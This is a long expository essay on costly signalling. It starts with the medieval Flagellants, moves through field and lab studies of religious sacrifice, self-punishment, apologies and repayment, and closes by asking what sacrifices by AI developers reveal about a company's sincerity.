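A man who believed that penance would win God's forgiveness had a reason to march that a sceptic lacked. Suppose the 33 days are a burden of 100 to either man, the crowd's food and admiration are worth 20 to either, and the believer values forgiveness at 150. The believer would gain 70 by marching and the sceptic would lose 80, so only the believer marches. Marching therefore distinguishes the believer from the sceptic even if the whip hurts both equally.

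The whipping may also have hurt some flagellants less than others. In the 1360s, Konrad Schmid led a secret flagellant sect in Thuringia, in central Germany. According to *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, its members thought of their bloody skins as clothes for a wedding feast. Someone who sees his wounds that way presumably finds them easier to bear than a fraud would.

One could object, with some justification, that the penance was addressed to God and was never a signal to other people. According to Christian History Institute, the eleventh-century cardinal Peter Damian, a famous advocate of self-whipping, did it naked because it hurt more and helped him control his lusts. Neither reason requires an audience. Cohn quotes a fourteenth-century friar who shut himself in his cell one winter night and beat himself until the scourge broke into three pieces.

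But an act can inform observers even if it isn't meant to, just as Spence's employers learn something from a student who went to college for love of the subject. Whipping oneself in private is stronger evidence of sincerity, since a man who does it where nobody can reward him has little motive except belief. The friar's beating would be better evidence of faith than the same beating in a market square if anyone else had seen it. Similarly, of a Flagellant's three daily whippings, the one in his bedroom at night would have revealed the most about him, but the crowd could not see it.

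The Flagellants also meant their processions for a human audience. Catholic Online describes the penitents of 1260 as scourging themselves for the sins of the whole world while calling the faithful to repentance. A history at CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, says the Flagellants took monastic self-mortification into the public square and adapted it to impress the impenitent. Doing penance in public made it easier to see, but weaker as evidence because the crowd rewarded it.

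### Would he behave well afterwards?

How a sincere penitent treats other people depends on what else he thinks God wants. In the Low Countries, Flagellants and crowds of the poor burned and drowned Jews "because they thought to please God in that way", in words Cohn quotes. If that was their motive, their sincerity was part of the reason they killed. A spectator who correctly judged from their bleeding that they were devout would have been badly mistaken to conclude that he was safe.

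The evidence from Italy in 1260 looks more encouraging, since robbers returned loot and enemies made peace. The Franciscan chronicler Salimbene, who travelled with the penitents that autumn, writes that people confessed so earnestly that the priests hardly had time to eat (translation from the website Elfinspell).

Legal measures also supported the Flagellants' peacemaking, however. Vallerani (2004), in *Movimenti di pace in un comune di Popolo*, connects the processions at Perugia with a popular party's attempt to establish its government in the town. On 5 April 1260, at about the time the processions began, that party passed severe laws against carrying weapons and forming factions. The town then declared two fortnights of public holiday so that people could take part. Afterwards the council gave legal protection to the peace agreements that enemies had made during the processions, and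 it strengthened the chief magistrate's power to impose peace, even on people who did not want it.

A man who has been whipped can't undo the pain, but he can still resume his feud the next morning. A peace agreement enforced by the courts restricts what he can do afterwards. Insofar as the peace at Perugia lasted, the courts deserve some of the credit that a spectator might have given to the penance.

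The recruits of 1349 swore an oath, but only to obey the Master until the march was over. How well a man behaved under it therefore depended on the Master's orders.

### Could he absolve, heal or avert the plague?

A display can reveal only what influences the sender's decision to make it. A man whips himself because of what he believes and wants. Whether he can actually forgive sins, or whether God will spare the town, doesn't affect that decision unless he somehow knows the answer. A man who is mistaken about his powers will be as willing to bleed as one who is right, so more blood doesn't help observers tell them apart.

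The crowds thought self-denial gave holy men their power to work miracles. If God does reward suffering in this way, it's sensible to bring a sick child to a man with a bleeding back. But the argument depends entirely on that assumption, which the whipping cannot test. Healings could have tested it roughly, if somebody had counted the failures and allowed for the patients who would have recovered anyway. Absolution is harder to test, because nobody alive can check whether God has forgiven a sin.

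People in the Low Countries had made a similar mistake a century earlier. In 1224 a hermit appeared in a forest between Tournai and Valenciennes, where he lived in a hut made of branches. A rumour spread that he was Baldwin, Count of Flanders, who had died in Bulgarian captivity nearly twenty years before. In Cohn's account, the hermit insisted on completing his penance in the forest before he accepted the title. People kissed the scars of his supposed martyrdom and drank his bathwater. His hardships may have been real, but they didn't prove he was Baldwin, because an impostor could have endured them too.

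King Louis VIII of France instead questioned the hermit about things the real Baldwin must have known, and the hermit could not recall them. In Salimbene's version, he could not say who had knighted him. The hermit turned out to be Bertrand of Ray, a serf and former minstrel. The real count could have answered easily, but an impostor could not have answered however much he was willing to endure, so a short conversation told them apart when the hardship had not.

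Even a willingness to die for a belief is no evidence that it is true. Schmid announced that the Last Judgement would take place in 1369, and many of his followers sold their belongings and stopped working. He probably died at the stake in 1368, but the sect lasted for more than a century after that. After mass trials at Sangerhausen between 1414 and 1416, most of the accused recanted and went free, but local princes began seizing them again once the inquisitor left. The authorities burned the leader and two disciples, who refused to recant. Recanting would have saved these three, at least for a while, so it is hard to doubt their sincerity, but Schmid's predicted date for the Last Judgement had passed more than forty years earlier.

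People could in principle have checked the promise to avert the plague, unlike the promise of absolution. But the bands had usually moved on by the time the disease arrived, so they were seldom there to answer for a failure. If the plague did come, a believer could say that the town had not repented enough, because the heavenly letter promised mercy only to people who mended their ways.

A single case could be misleading. The Flagellants reached Bohemia in March 1349, and Cohn says the plague never did, because mountains protected the country. A Bohemian who watched the processions would have seen the rite followed by the result it promised. To find out whether the penance worked, he would have had to compare many towns that welcomed the Flagellants with many that kept them out, such as Erfurt and Osnabrück.

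### Who joined once the crowds were generous?

The inference to sincerity was the best of the four, but it probably also grew weaker as the movement became popular. If the crowd's reward in the earlier example rises from 20 to 120, the believer gains 170 by marching and the sceptic gains 20, so both march.

The Flagellants' real rewards included food, lodging, money from the towns and a reputation for holiness. Joining also gave a wanted man some protection, because he was hooded and belonged to a large band that the townspeople admired. The leaders had more to gain, since every recruit swore to obey them and believed they could forgive his sins.

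Cohn reports a change in membership that fits this. Most of the marchers were always peasants and artisans, but as the nobles and rich townsmen left, vagabonds, bankrupts, outlaws and criminals joined. This could happen even if the newcomers were no less devout than the men they replaced. A merchant who marched lost a month's trade and did not need the free supper. A vagabond had no trade to lose, was used to sleeping rough, and probably ate better than before. What a man gave up and what he gained depended heavily on his wealth, so joining became weaker and weaker evidence of his faith.

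The evidence for this change is not very strong. Most of the chroniclers were hostile clerics, and a cleric who wanted the movement banned could easily say that criminals had taken it over. Cohn tells much the same story about the earlier outbreaks. In Italy in 1260 people of all classes joined but only the poor persevered, and in Germany soon afterwards the movement ended up in the hands of weavers, cobblers and smiths. This pattern may reflect how such movements usually develop or how chroniclers usually described them.

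The Flagellants' rules required each recruit to bring fourpence a day, which comes to 132 pence, or eleven shillings, for the full term. Few vagabonds or bankrupts can have had that much, so either the bands stopped enforcing the rule or the chroniclers exaggerated how many destitute men joined. Penance is for people who have something to repent, so finding criminals in a procession of penitents is not suspicious in itself. In 1260 the confessions of criminals counted as one of the movement's successes.

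Rich men may have had other reasons to leave. Excitement in each region lasted only about three months, and the quarrel with the Church made membership riskier for anyone with property or an office to lose.

The best evidence that most of the Flagellants remained sincere is that Pope Clement, their chief opponent, treated most of them in his bull as misled rather than dishonest, although he had every reason to call them frauds. The change in membership probably made the display weaker evidence of sincerity, but not worthless.

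### When taking part becomes compulsory

A display can also stop distinguishing more committed people from less committed ones if staying out becomes too damaging. *Runaway signals* (Lie-Panis and Dessalles, 2022) models how this might happen. In the model, people differ in their commitment to the group, which nobody can observe directly, and the display is less of a burden for the more committed. Onlookers choose whom to follow from among the people they see making the display. Without further pressure, the least committed stay out, so taking part is evidence of greater commitment.

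The model then lets people who have made the display pay to denounce someone who has not. A denunciation draws attention to the denouncer's own sacrifice and harms the target. If a share π of the population makes the display and all of them denounce, then the average abstainer loses

π × h ÷ (1 − π),

where h is the harm from one denunciation. When half the population takes part, this is just h. At 90% it is 9h, and at 99% it is 99h, because more and more accusers are picking on fewer and fewer targets.

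Lie-Panis and Dessalles show that everyone will join if the cost to the least committed person, plus the cost of denouncing, is less than

s + 2√(hs),

where s is the value of one follower. Suppose s and h are both 100 and denouncing is free. The threshold is then 300. A display that costs the least committed person 250 would have kept that person out in the absence of denunciations, but with them everybody takes part. The display no longer tells onlookers anything, yet it can persist, because the first person to stop would be the obvious target. The most committed people, who can no longer stand out, may then adopt a harsher display, and the same process can spread that one too. This continues until the next step costs more than it brings in.

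Italy in 1260 fits the first part of this model rather well. According to Genoese chronicles that Henderson quotes, people at first mocked the penitents as fools and madmen. Some onlookers said they would never beat themselves, but the penitents could do it as much as they liked. But soon the whole city joined in for three days.

At Parma the pressure had gone further. Salimbene writes that anyone who would not scourge himself "was held worse than the Devil", and that everyone pointed at him as a limb of Satan. He adds that such people soon died or fell seriously ill. Salimbene admired the movement, so he had no obvious motive to discredit it by inventing this pressure. With so many people whipping themselves, the man who refused was the one who stood out. A whipping at Parma can therefore have revealed little about anyone's faith, since many people would have done it just to avoid being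 pointed at.

Pallavicino, the lord of Cremona, set up gallows on the bank of the Po for any flagellants who crossed the river. According to Salimbene, many young men of Parma were determined to cross anyway and were glad to die for the faith. Crossing would have distinguished them from neighbours who whipped themselves only to fit in. But Parma's chief magistrate, with Salimbene's approval, forbade anyone to cross, so their determination was never tested.

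The model fits 1349 less well. The marchers were volunteers and a minority, even in a town as enthusiastic as Strasbourg. Their main victims were Jews, and they also attacked priests who contradicted them, but Cohn describes no attacks on ordinary Christians merely for staying at home. There is also little sign that the penance grew harsher, since Cohn found the same rite and the same 33 days almost everywhere until the last stage. The Flagellants' claims about themselves did grow, but making those claims required little sacrifice.

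Lie-Panis and Dessalles also assume that only people who have made the display can denounce others. In reality, a hypocrite can denounce others too, unless there is some penalty for getting caught.

### The Italian brotherhoods

In Italy, lay brotherhoods also whipped themselves for centuries, with very different results. Bologna's had statutes as early as 1260. Henderson finds the first record of a flagellant company in Florence in 1320, and at least fifteen there by 1400. Some had as few as twelve members. They scourged themselves in memory of Christ's Passion and held a commemorative service every month and usually a commemorative meal once a year. They had written statutes, and one Florentine company's records of the punishments it gave its members between 1364 and 1404 still survive.

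According to an encyclopedia article at CCEL, these associations followed all the Church's rules and enjoyed its favour. Cohn writes that they flourished openly in every important town, whereas the authorities in Germany always suspected such groups of heresy and often of revolution.

Unlike a flagellant in the marching bands, a brotherhood member could not win strangers' admiration and move on to the next town. The few men who judged him knew how he lived, would see him again the next month, and could punish him, so they did not have to guess his character from his wounds.

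This comparison does not prove that the brothers were more sincere than the marchers. Church supervision may have made the brothers more obedient, and Italy differed from Germany in other ways. But nationality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A few years before 1349, an Italian flagellant movement escaped the clergy's control, and its leader, a former hermit named Domenico Savi, claimed to be the Son of God. The same penance accompanied orderly conduct in one setting and wild claims or violence in another, so it is a poor guide to how a penitent would behave.

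### Four questions to ask of a sacrifice

An observer can put the same four questions to anyone who offers a sacrifice as proof of good intentions.

1. **Would it cost an insincere sender more?** The size of the loss doesn't settle this. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, attribute honest signals to trade-offs rather than to costs, and the useful comparison is between what each type of sender would give up and what each would get in return.

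2. **What reward does it bring at once?** Praise, money, followers and protection all count, whether or not the sender was seeking them. The answer can change while the sacrifice stays the same, so the early senders may deserve more trust than those who join after it has become popular. If people punish those who abstain, escaping that punishment is a reward too.

3. **Which trait does it reveal?** It may be sincerity, but it may also be wealth, obedience or having little to lose. Where it is sincerity, the observer still needs to ask what the sender sincerely believes, and whether acting on that belief would be good for anyone else.

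4. **Who can check the result?** The check has to come soon enough for someone to hold the sender responsible, and it has to come from a person who would notice a failure and be free to report it. A promise about something that may never happen is especially hard to check, because keeping it and being lucky can look the same.

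## Do painful or expensive displays track commitment in studies of living people?

Researchers who study living people can ask neighbours about one another, record what people do with money in private, and assign a sacrifice at random. These methods bring them closer than any chronicler could get to learning how many insincere people would hurt themselves for a crowd's admiration. Their studies mainly cover costly religious acts and what people suffer or pay after doing wrong. In both areas, the evidence that costly displays win trust is stronger than the evidence that the people who make them deserve it.

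### Communes, villages and a festival

The best-known test uses historical records. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that, among 200 American communes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, religious ones lasted 25.3 years on average and secular ones 6.4. Sosis and Bressler (2003) then counted the sacrifices that 83 communes required of their members, such as celibacy, fasting, handing over belongings, or giving up meat, alcohol or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, which is what we would expect if strict rules keep out people who would live off the others' work. Sosis and Bressler found no such pattern among secular communes.

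In *Religious signaling and prosociality*, a review of this and many other studies, Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of requirements did not predict whether a commune broke up over money or internal disputes. Sosis and Bressler had treated these two causes as failures of cooperation. A commune's long life can also have other explanations. Members who have given away their property and lost touch with outsiders may stay because they have nowhere to go, and an old commune has had more time to accumulate rules.

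Power's *Discerning devotion* (2016) draws on 20 months of fieldwork in two South Indian villages with Hindu and Christian residents. The research team asked 782 adults, 97% of the total, to name fellow villagers with good qualities such as generosity. Northover and colleagues report from this study that the odds of being named as generous were 1.83 times as high for people who worshipped at a church or temple every week. The odds were 1.04 times as high for each additional unit on a scale that combined the frequency and cost of a person's public rituals, such as walking on hot coals. Frequent possession by a deity had no reliable effect.

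Those two ratios use different scales, but Power also calculated how each practice changed a typical villager's chance of friendship. A 30-year-old woman had a 4.1% chance of a mutually supportive relationship with another woman of her caste with whom she shared one friend. Weekly worship raised that chance to 4.6%, one difficult and costly public ritual in the past year raised it to 4.4%, and repeated possession lowered it to 3.5%. Weekly worship therefore helped her at least as much as a dramatic ordeal, perhaps because someone insincere would find it tedious to keep up for years.

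In the short term, the more dramatic acts slightly increased the share of villagers who thought of the performer as strong and hardworking. Firewalking plausibly reveals those traits. But Power measured what the neighbours believed, so the results don't show whether devout villagers were more generous. People who have known each other for years are probably roughly right about each other's generosity, but they will have learned it from daily dealings as well as from worship.

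Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) measured behavior instead, at a Hindu festival in Mauritius. Some worshippers there perform the kavadi, a rite in which they pierce their bodies with needles and skewers, drag carts for over four hours by hooks through their skin, and climb a mountain barefoot. The researchers paid 86 people to answer a survey, then let them donate some of the money anonymously to a temple. People who had just performed the kavadi gave more than those who had just prayed and sung, by a fairly large 0.73 standard deviations. People who had only watched the kavadi gave 1.20 standard deviations more than those who had prayed and sung, though the difference between watchers and performers could have been due to chance.

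A later experiment in Mauritius tested honesty. In each of 30 rounds, players privately chose whether they or an anonymous Hindu in a distant village should get some money, then rolled a die that could reverse the choice. Nobody could catch a player cheating, but over many rounds cheats would end up with more money than expected by chance. Players divided the money slightly more fairly if they performed the kavadi more often, but not if they prayed or went on pilgrimage more often.

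In a 2021 study of the same festival, Xygalatas and colleagues also found that poorer participants tended to take more piercings, while better-off ones tended to carry larger and more expensive shrines. An onlooker who judged devotion by only one of these displays would therefore underrate the group that favoured the other.

### What watching does to the audience

Signalling theory doesn't readily explain why people who only watched the kavadi gave so much. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a painful or expensive act mainly affects the people who see it. People learn most of their beliefs from others, who may be lying, and Henrich argued that they protect themselves by paying attention to what a speaker does. Someone who says a wild mushroom is safe is more persuasive after eating one, because a person who thought it was poisonous wouldn't eat it. Henrich calls such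 acts credibility-enhancing displays.

A spectator can learn something about the performer, as the signalling account holds, and also come to share the performer's belief and perhaps make sacrifices for it, as Henrich's account holds. The donations in Mauritius fit Henrich's account but support it only weakly, because the researchers measured gifts rather than beliefs, and the people who chose to watch may already have been the most devout.

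If Henrich is right, costly acts can spread false beliefs as effectively as true ones. Eating a mushroom is good evidence that the eater thinks it safe, and some evidence that it is safe, because the eater may have eaten it before. By the next morning, everyone will know whether it was. No such result shows whether an act of penance has won God's forgiveness. If a penitent acquired his belief by watching another man bleed, his own bleeding is no further evidence that the belief is true. The same holds for a thousand converts who were all moved by that sight, although a newcomer would see them as independent witnesses.

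### Paying to join a group

In field studies, it is hard to tell whether costly acts attract committed people or make people committed. *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) separated the two possibilities in four preregistered experiments with about 1,450 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,363 remained in the final samples.

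The experiments used a public goods game. Each of four players has $2 and can put any part of it into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing and benefits from what the others put in. The researchers first classified players as cooperative or selfish from their choices in a preliminary game, and about half were of each type. Players then chose between two groups. Both asked for high contributions, but one also required members to show their good intentions by giving up some money, which went to nobody. The amount was 5 cents for some players and 30 cents for others.

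The second and third experiments added a rival team. The team with the larger pool took a quarter of the other team's pool, and players could say whether they would give up an extra dollar to destroy $2 of the rival's pool. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

| Experiment | How players entered the fee-paying group | Share of remaining money contributed, with fee | Without fee | Would pay to harm the rival, with fee | Without fee |
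|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By choice, no rival | 60% | 47% | – | – |
| 2 | By choice, with a rival | 68% | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| 3 | By choice, with a rival, fee taken from a separate bonus | 67% | 47% | 48% | 33% |
| 4 | By random assignment, with a rival | 58% | 55% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who chose to pay contributed far more than those who didn't, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers decided at random who had to pay. Those made to pay were only slightly less likely to give nothing. The fee in the first three experiments must therefore have worked mainly by sorting people who already differed. This is stronger evidence than any field study provides, because random assignment rules out most other explanations.

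It also counts against the old idea in psychology that harsh initiations create loyalty. Many people have supposed this since 1959, when Aronson and Mills found that women who had gone through an embarrassing initiation valued the group they joined more highly. Lang and colleagues cite a recent study of university fraternities that found no reliable link between the severity of hazing and later commitment. They allow that shared pain may bind people in ways that a small loss of money does not.

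A larger fee was not generally better at distinguishing cooperative players from selfish ones. In the first experiment, 45% of cooperative players and 20% of selfish ones chose to pay 5 cents, while 38% and 33%, respectively, chose to pay 30 cents. With the two kinds equally common, Bayes' rule implies that a 5-cent payment should raise an observer's belief that the player is cooperative from 50% to 69%, and a 30-cent payment only to 54%. The third experiment showed a similar pattern.

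Lang and colleagues suggest that selfish players expected the expensive group to contain more generous people whom they could exploit. If so, a higher entry price also made the group more attractive to selfish players. But when the researchers asked players in the third experiment what they expected others to contribute, the answers showed no sign of this expectation, so the explanation remains a guess.

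The second experiment was an exception. There the fee reduced what players could contribute against their rivals, and only 29 of the 156 people who faced the 30-cent fee paid it. They gave 83% of what they had left, and teams of such people won 78% of simulated contests. But most cooperative players also declined to pay, so refusing was often not a sign of selfishness. In an earlier experiment with Czech students, who played repeated rounds with the same partners, a 15% fee sorted people well, with 57% of cooperative players accepting it compared with 32% of free-riders.

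Payers were also more willing than others to spend money on hurting the rival team. Their sacrifice signaled loyalty to their own side, which gave outsiders reason for alarm. The Flagellants' victims had the same reason to fear men who were sincere.

### Pilgrims and strangers

In Lang and colleagues' game, the players' later contributions showed who was really cooperative. Most studies of how observers react to sacrifice have no such check. *Religious costly signal induces more trustworthiness than secular costly signal* (Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2023) is a careful example, reporting five studies on the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela in Spain.

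The first two studies showed that pilgrims care about effort. When 76 of them listed what makes a real pilgrim, physical effort was the most prominent trait, ahead of kindness and religion. Among 312 who had just arrived, those who had walked further felt slightly more like real pilgrims. In the other three studies, Spanish volunteers rated people's trustworthiness from Facebook posts that the researchers had invented.

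In the first of these, with 473 volunteers, Christians rated religious pilgrims and non-believers rated secular ones. Both groups trusted pilgrims more than people who had posted about a motor race and a good dinner. They trusted pilgrims who travelled 800 kilometres about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those who travelled 115. The researchers had predicted that distance would increase trust more in the religious setting, but the difference between the settings was too small to rule out chance.

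The next study compared pilgrims with ordinary long-distance hikers. Hikers also gained trust, apparently because readers thought they had self-control. After the researchers adjusted for perceived self-control, readers still trusted religious pilgrims slightly more than some of the people who posted about less strenuous activities, but this was not true of hikers.

In the last study, 385 Christians each read one post, either by a pilgrim who walked to show religious conviction or by someone who walked for an environmental cause. Walking the longer distance, 800 kilometres, raised trust in the pilgrim by 0.87 standard deviations. For the environmental walker, the rise was only 0.15 and could have been due to chance. Chvaja and colleagues conclude that costly acts work better within a religion, though they acknowledge that their non-believers, unlike the Christians, did not form a group with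 shared rules. They also did not test how committed environmentalists would judge the environmental walker.

The experiments show that readers reward effort, but not whether they should, because the people in the posts were invented and no judgment of them could be right or wrong.

Other work suggests that a display can earn trust without much sacrifice. McCullough and colleagues (2016) showed American students photographs of men's faces, some with the cross of ashes that many Christians wear on Ash Wednesday, a mark anyone can put on at almost no expense. Christian and non-Christian students alike thought the marked men more trustworthy and offered them more money in a game where the recipient could keep it all.

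### Are the devout more trustworthy?

Northover and colleagues reviewed the evidence on this question and called it "inconclusive". They consider it much better established that members of a religion see its more observant members as trustworthy. Most of the effects they found were small to moderate.

The mixed results come from many kinds of study:

- In New Zealand, Christians who spent more hours on religious practice were not reliably more generous to other Christians in an economic game.
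- On religious kibbutzim in Israel, men who went to synagogue more often took less from a shared fund, but the same was not true of women.
- On Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, people who prayed more cheated less in a version of the die game, while going to church more often made no difference.
- Followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, contributed more to a common pool with fellow members if they were more observant.
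- Across 60 societies, costlier rites for men went with more frequent warfare, but had no connection with more direct measures of cooperation such as sharing food.

These studies use different measures and often small samples, so the null results don't prove that devotion is uninformative. One result supports the theory: the kavadi, the most painful of the three practices in the Mauritian honesty experiment, was the only one associated with fairer play. But on Tanna, private prayer was a better predictor than public worship, even though it couldn't have impressed anyone else.

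A study of Indonesia's financial crisis of 1997–98 shows how material need can affect religious displays. The hardest-hit households tended to increase their attendance at communal Qur'an study, where people often donated to the mosque and some of the money could go to the poor. Households that increased their attendance were 49% less likely to lack money or credit for necessities four months later, compared with 23% for those whose attendance did not change and 6% for those that never went. Where banks or small lenders offered credit, the hardest-hit households did not become more observant. This pattern suggests that part of the new devotion was a response to the help that came with it, though some people were presumably seeking comfort.

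Observers may rely less on such displays once they have better evidence. In an experiment by Blais and colleagues (2018), Christians judged whether a partner, actually a computer, was telling the truth about each of 100 coin tosses. The partner's profile described him as either almost always or never volunteering for religious causes. On the first toss, before participants had any record to judge by, 45 trusted the partner who volunteered and 43 trusted the one who didn't, a difference well within chance. Every partner told the truth 66% of the time, and participants came to trust both kinds about 66% of the time.

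### Pain after a wrong

A wrongdoer who suffers voluntarily may be trying to show remorse, which is different from loyalty to a group. Psychologists long doubted that guilty people want to suffer, and an influential 1994 review found little evidence that they do. Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009), in *When Guilt Evokes Self-Punishment*, found that guilt can lead to self-punishment when people cannot make amends. Guilty participants denied themselves pleasures in an imagined scenario. In an experiment, people who believed that their lack of effort had cost a partner money later fined themselves. The researchers named this the Dobby effect, after the Harry Potter house-elf who hurts himself whenever he thinks he has done wrong.

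Brock Bastian and colleagues told students that they were in a study of mental and physical acuity, according to the University of Queensland's *Self-inflicted pain eases guilt* (2011). Some students wrote about a time when they had shut somebody out, and others wrote about an everyday event. The students then put a hand in a bucket of water. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scales of Justice* reports that the guilty students, who had written about shutting somebody out, kept their hand in ice water longer and found it more painful than the others did.

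The pain seems to have relieved the students' guilt. Discover reports that guilty students who had used ice water ended with less than half as much guilt as those who had used warm water. But Pacific Standard's *Feel the Pain, Expel the Guilt* notes that guilt fell after warm water too. Some of the relief must therefore have come from something else, such as the passage of time.

In *Moral masochism* (2013), Yoel Inbar and colleagues let people set the strength of the electric shocks they received. Those who had first written about something that made them feel guilty chose stronger shocks than those who had written about a sad or neutral event, and the stronger the shocks, the more their guilt eased. The study had only 46 students across the three conditions, according to GoodTherapy's *Guilt May Fuel the Impulse to Injure Oneself*.

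These results give observers some reason to read chosen pain as a sign of guilt, since people who felt guilty chose more of it. But nobody in the experiments stood to gain money or followers by suffering, so the results don't show how many people who feel no guilt would choose pain for a reward.

People may also punish themselves for acts that have no victim. Schei, Sheikh and Schnall (2019), in *Atoning Past Indulgences*, found that women who recalled overeating kept a hand in cold water longer than women who recalled something neutral. Overeating wrongs nobody else, so it's hard to interpret their pain as an attempt to repair a relationship.

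If pain eases guilt, it could weaken the urge to make amends. Schei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who washed their hands after recalling an unethical deed were less likely to volunteer to help someone. That experiment tested washing rather than pain, and the ice-water and shock experiments did not measure how participants treated other people afterwards. Still, a victim has reason to worry about a wrongdoer who can relieve guilt without making amends.

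### Apologies and repayment

Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe applied costly signalling to apologies, and predicted that victims would trust a costly apology more than words alone. Komiya, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, report that victims see costly amends as more sincere than words alone, and that the finding held in seven countries. However, their standard example of costly amends is compensation, which helps the victim as well as hurting the wrongdoer, so results of this kind can't show whether the benefit to the victim or the cost to the wrongdoer persuades people.

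An apology can still help repair a friendship without compensation. Komiya and colleagues asked 51 American and 50 Japanese students to imagine that a friend had, for example, borrowed a book and stained it. The students rated how much they would want to stay friends if the friend did nothing, apologised, replaced the book without apologising, or did both. Among Americans, an apology alone and a replacement alone raised the ratings by about the same amount (1.69 and 1.63 standard deviations). Among the Japanese, an apology alone raised them much more than a replacement alone (2.64 against 1.22). Doing both raised them most in both countries.

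Komiya and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people move house. If both parties expect to meet for years, a liar has a lot to lose, so even an apology without compensation is credible. When people can easily leave, victims have more reason to want something tangible. A game that varied how often players changed partners partly supported this idea. Compensation made victims more willing to continue when partners changed often, but the researchers could not confirm that apologies worked less well.

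Whether money can restore trust seems to depend on what went wrong. In *Is Trust for Sale?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2015), 127 Americans read about someone who had cost another person $100 through lack of skill or through insincerity. The wrongdoer then repaid nothing, $100 or $150. In *More Money, More Trust?* (2014), by the same researchers, 115 Belgian students were told that a player had kept €9 of a €10 pot to which both players had contributed equally. The table gives the average trust in the wrongdoer on a scale from 1 to 7.

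| The wrong | Who judged it | No repayment | Exact repayment | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Readers | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| Dishonesty | Readers | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Unfair division | The person who lost out | 2.31 | 4.51 | 3.51 |
| Unfair division | Observers | 2.69 | 3.80 | 3.80 |

Repayment restored a good deal of trust after incompetence but hardly any after dishonesty. The same pattern appeared when 137 Belgian students had to act on their judgement. They watched a player solve puzzles, first for his own benefit and then for a partner's. In one version he did badly both times. In the other he solved every puzzle when the money was his but only a few when it was his partner's, then blamed his lack of skill. The students could then choose him or his partner for another task. Repaying the loss made the odds of choosing him about five times as high if he was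 merely bad at puzzles, but if he had lied, neither repaying the loss nor repaying three times as much made a difference.

Haesevoets and colleagues explain this by arguing that people infer more about a person from one lie than from one failure. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, but people assume that only a dishonest person lies. Repayment does little to change that judgment, because a liar who hopes to be trusted again has as much reason to repay as an honest person does. In earlier research that they review, apologies worked best after incompetence, while denials and excuses worked best after dishonesty, at least until the truth came out. Anyone caught in a lie therefore has a strong reason to call it a mistake.

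The unfair division doesn't quite fit this pattern. Keeping €9 of €10 is selfish and deliberate, yet repayment restored much of the lost trust. Perhaps trust is easier to repair after an openly selfish act than after a lie.

### Would observers trust pain as much as repayment?

None of these experiments asked people to compare a wrongdoer who repaid the victim with one who suffered equally but repaid nothing, so the evidence is only indirect. The closest comparison involves overpayment, where the wrongdoer gives up more than repair requires. If observers rewarded sacrifice for its own sake, they should trust an overpayer more than someone who repays the exact amount. In the 2014 experiment, observers trusted both equally, and recipients trusted the overpayer less. But overpayment isn't pure self-punishment, because it also leaves the victim better off than the wrongdoer, which people may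 dislike in itself.

The Dobby effect, in which people punished themselves when they had no way to compensate the victim, is consistent with this. In remarks quoted by Discover, Nelissen suggested that self-punishment may show remorse "when there are no other less painful means available". If that is right, pain is a substitute for repair, and how an observer should interpret it depends on what else the wrongdoer could have done. Someone who has destroyed something irreplaceable can perhaps only show that he is sorry, but a thief who whips himself when he could return the money invites the suspicion that he would rather suffer than give it up.

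Repayment also helps the victim whatever the wrongdoer's motive, since a victim who gets $100 back is $100 better off even if the wrongdoer is a hypocrite. The wrongdoer's pain is worth nothing to the victim unless it is sincere. After dishonesty, though, the experiments suggest that money does not restore trust, and they give no reason to expect that pain would.

### From students to organisations

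Most of these findings come from individuals playing for small sums. In Lang and colleagues' game, the "high" cost was 30 cents. The players were anonymous strangers who met once, and each decided alone what to give up and bore the loss. In an organisation, the people who decide on a sacrifice may not be the ones who bear it, and they may have left by the time anyone finds out what it achieved. It is also unclear what an organisation's type is, since its leaders can disagree and a new leader can change its aims.

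The self-punishment experiments are especially hard to apply to AI developers because they depend on guilt, which organisations don't feel. A chief executive might accept a loss out of guilt, but a committee might equally have chosen that loss after weighing its effect on the public.

The compensation studies come closer, since companies do pay customers they have let down. Haesevoets and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that overcompensating dissatisfied customers after a product failure had few if any benefits. They knew of no study testing whether generous refunds impress the wider public, which is often the audience a company wants to reach.

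The communes are the only real organisations in this evidence, and the researchers could measure little about them except survival. An organisation can survive for reasons unrelated to its members' commitment, and a long-lived one may be committed to something that outsiders would not welcome. The games avoid that problem because the experimenter sees every contribution. Outsiders seldom have such a record to compare with a real organisation's sacrifices.

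## What have AI developers given up for safety, and who bore the cost?

Flagellants chose to march and bore the pain themselves, but a company's sacrifices usually fall on people other than those who chose them. When an AI developer delays a model, shareholders lose profit, customers wait longer for the product, and employees' shares may lose value. The executive who ordered the delay may lose very little. In 2023, for instance, Sam Altman ran OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, without owning any equity in it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023). A loss that falls on other people is weaker evidence about the person who chose it, though an executive who imposes one still risks a quarrel with investors.

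### Why a company is harder to read than a penitent

A company is made up of many people, so a display can't reveal its sincerity as it might reveal one person's. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that employees who publish ethical principles may mean them, yet outsiders may still learn nothing from the principles about what the company will do. Parts of a company can also work against each other. New York legislator Alex Bores complained that tech companies say one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company's type therefore depends partly on which people inside it prevail when they disagree.

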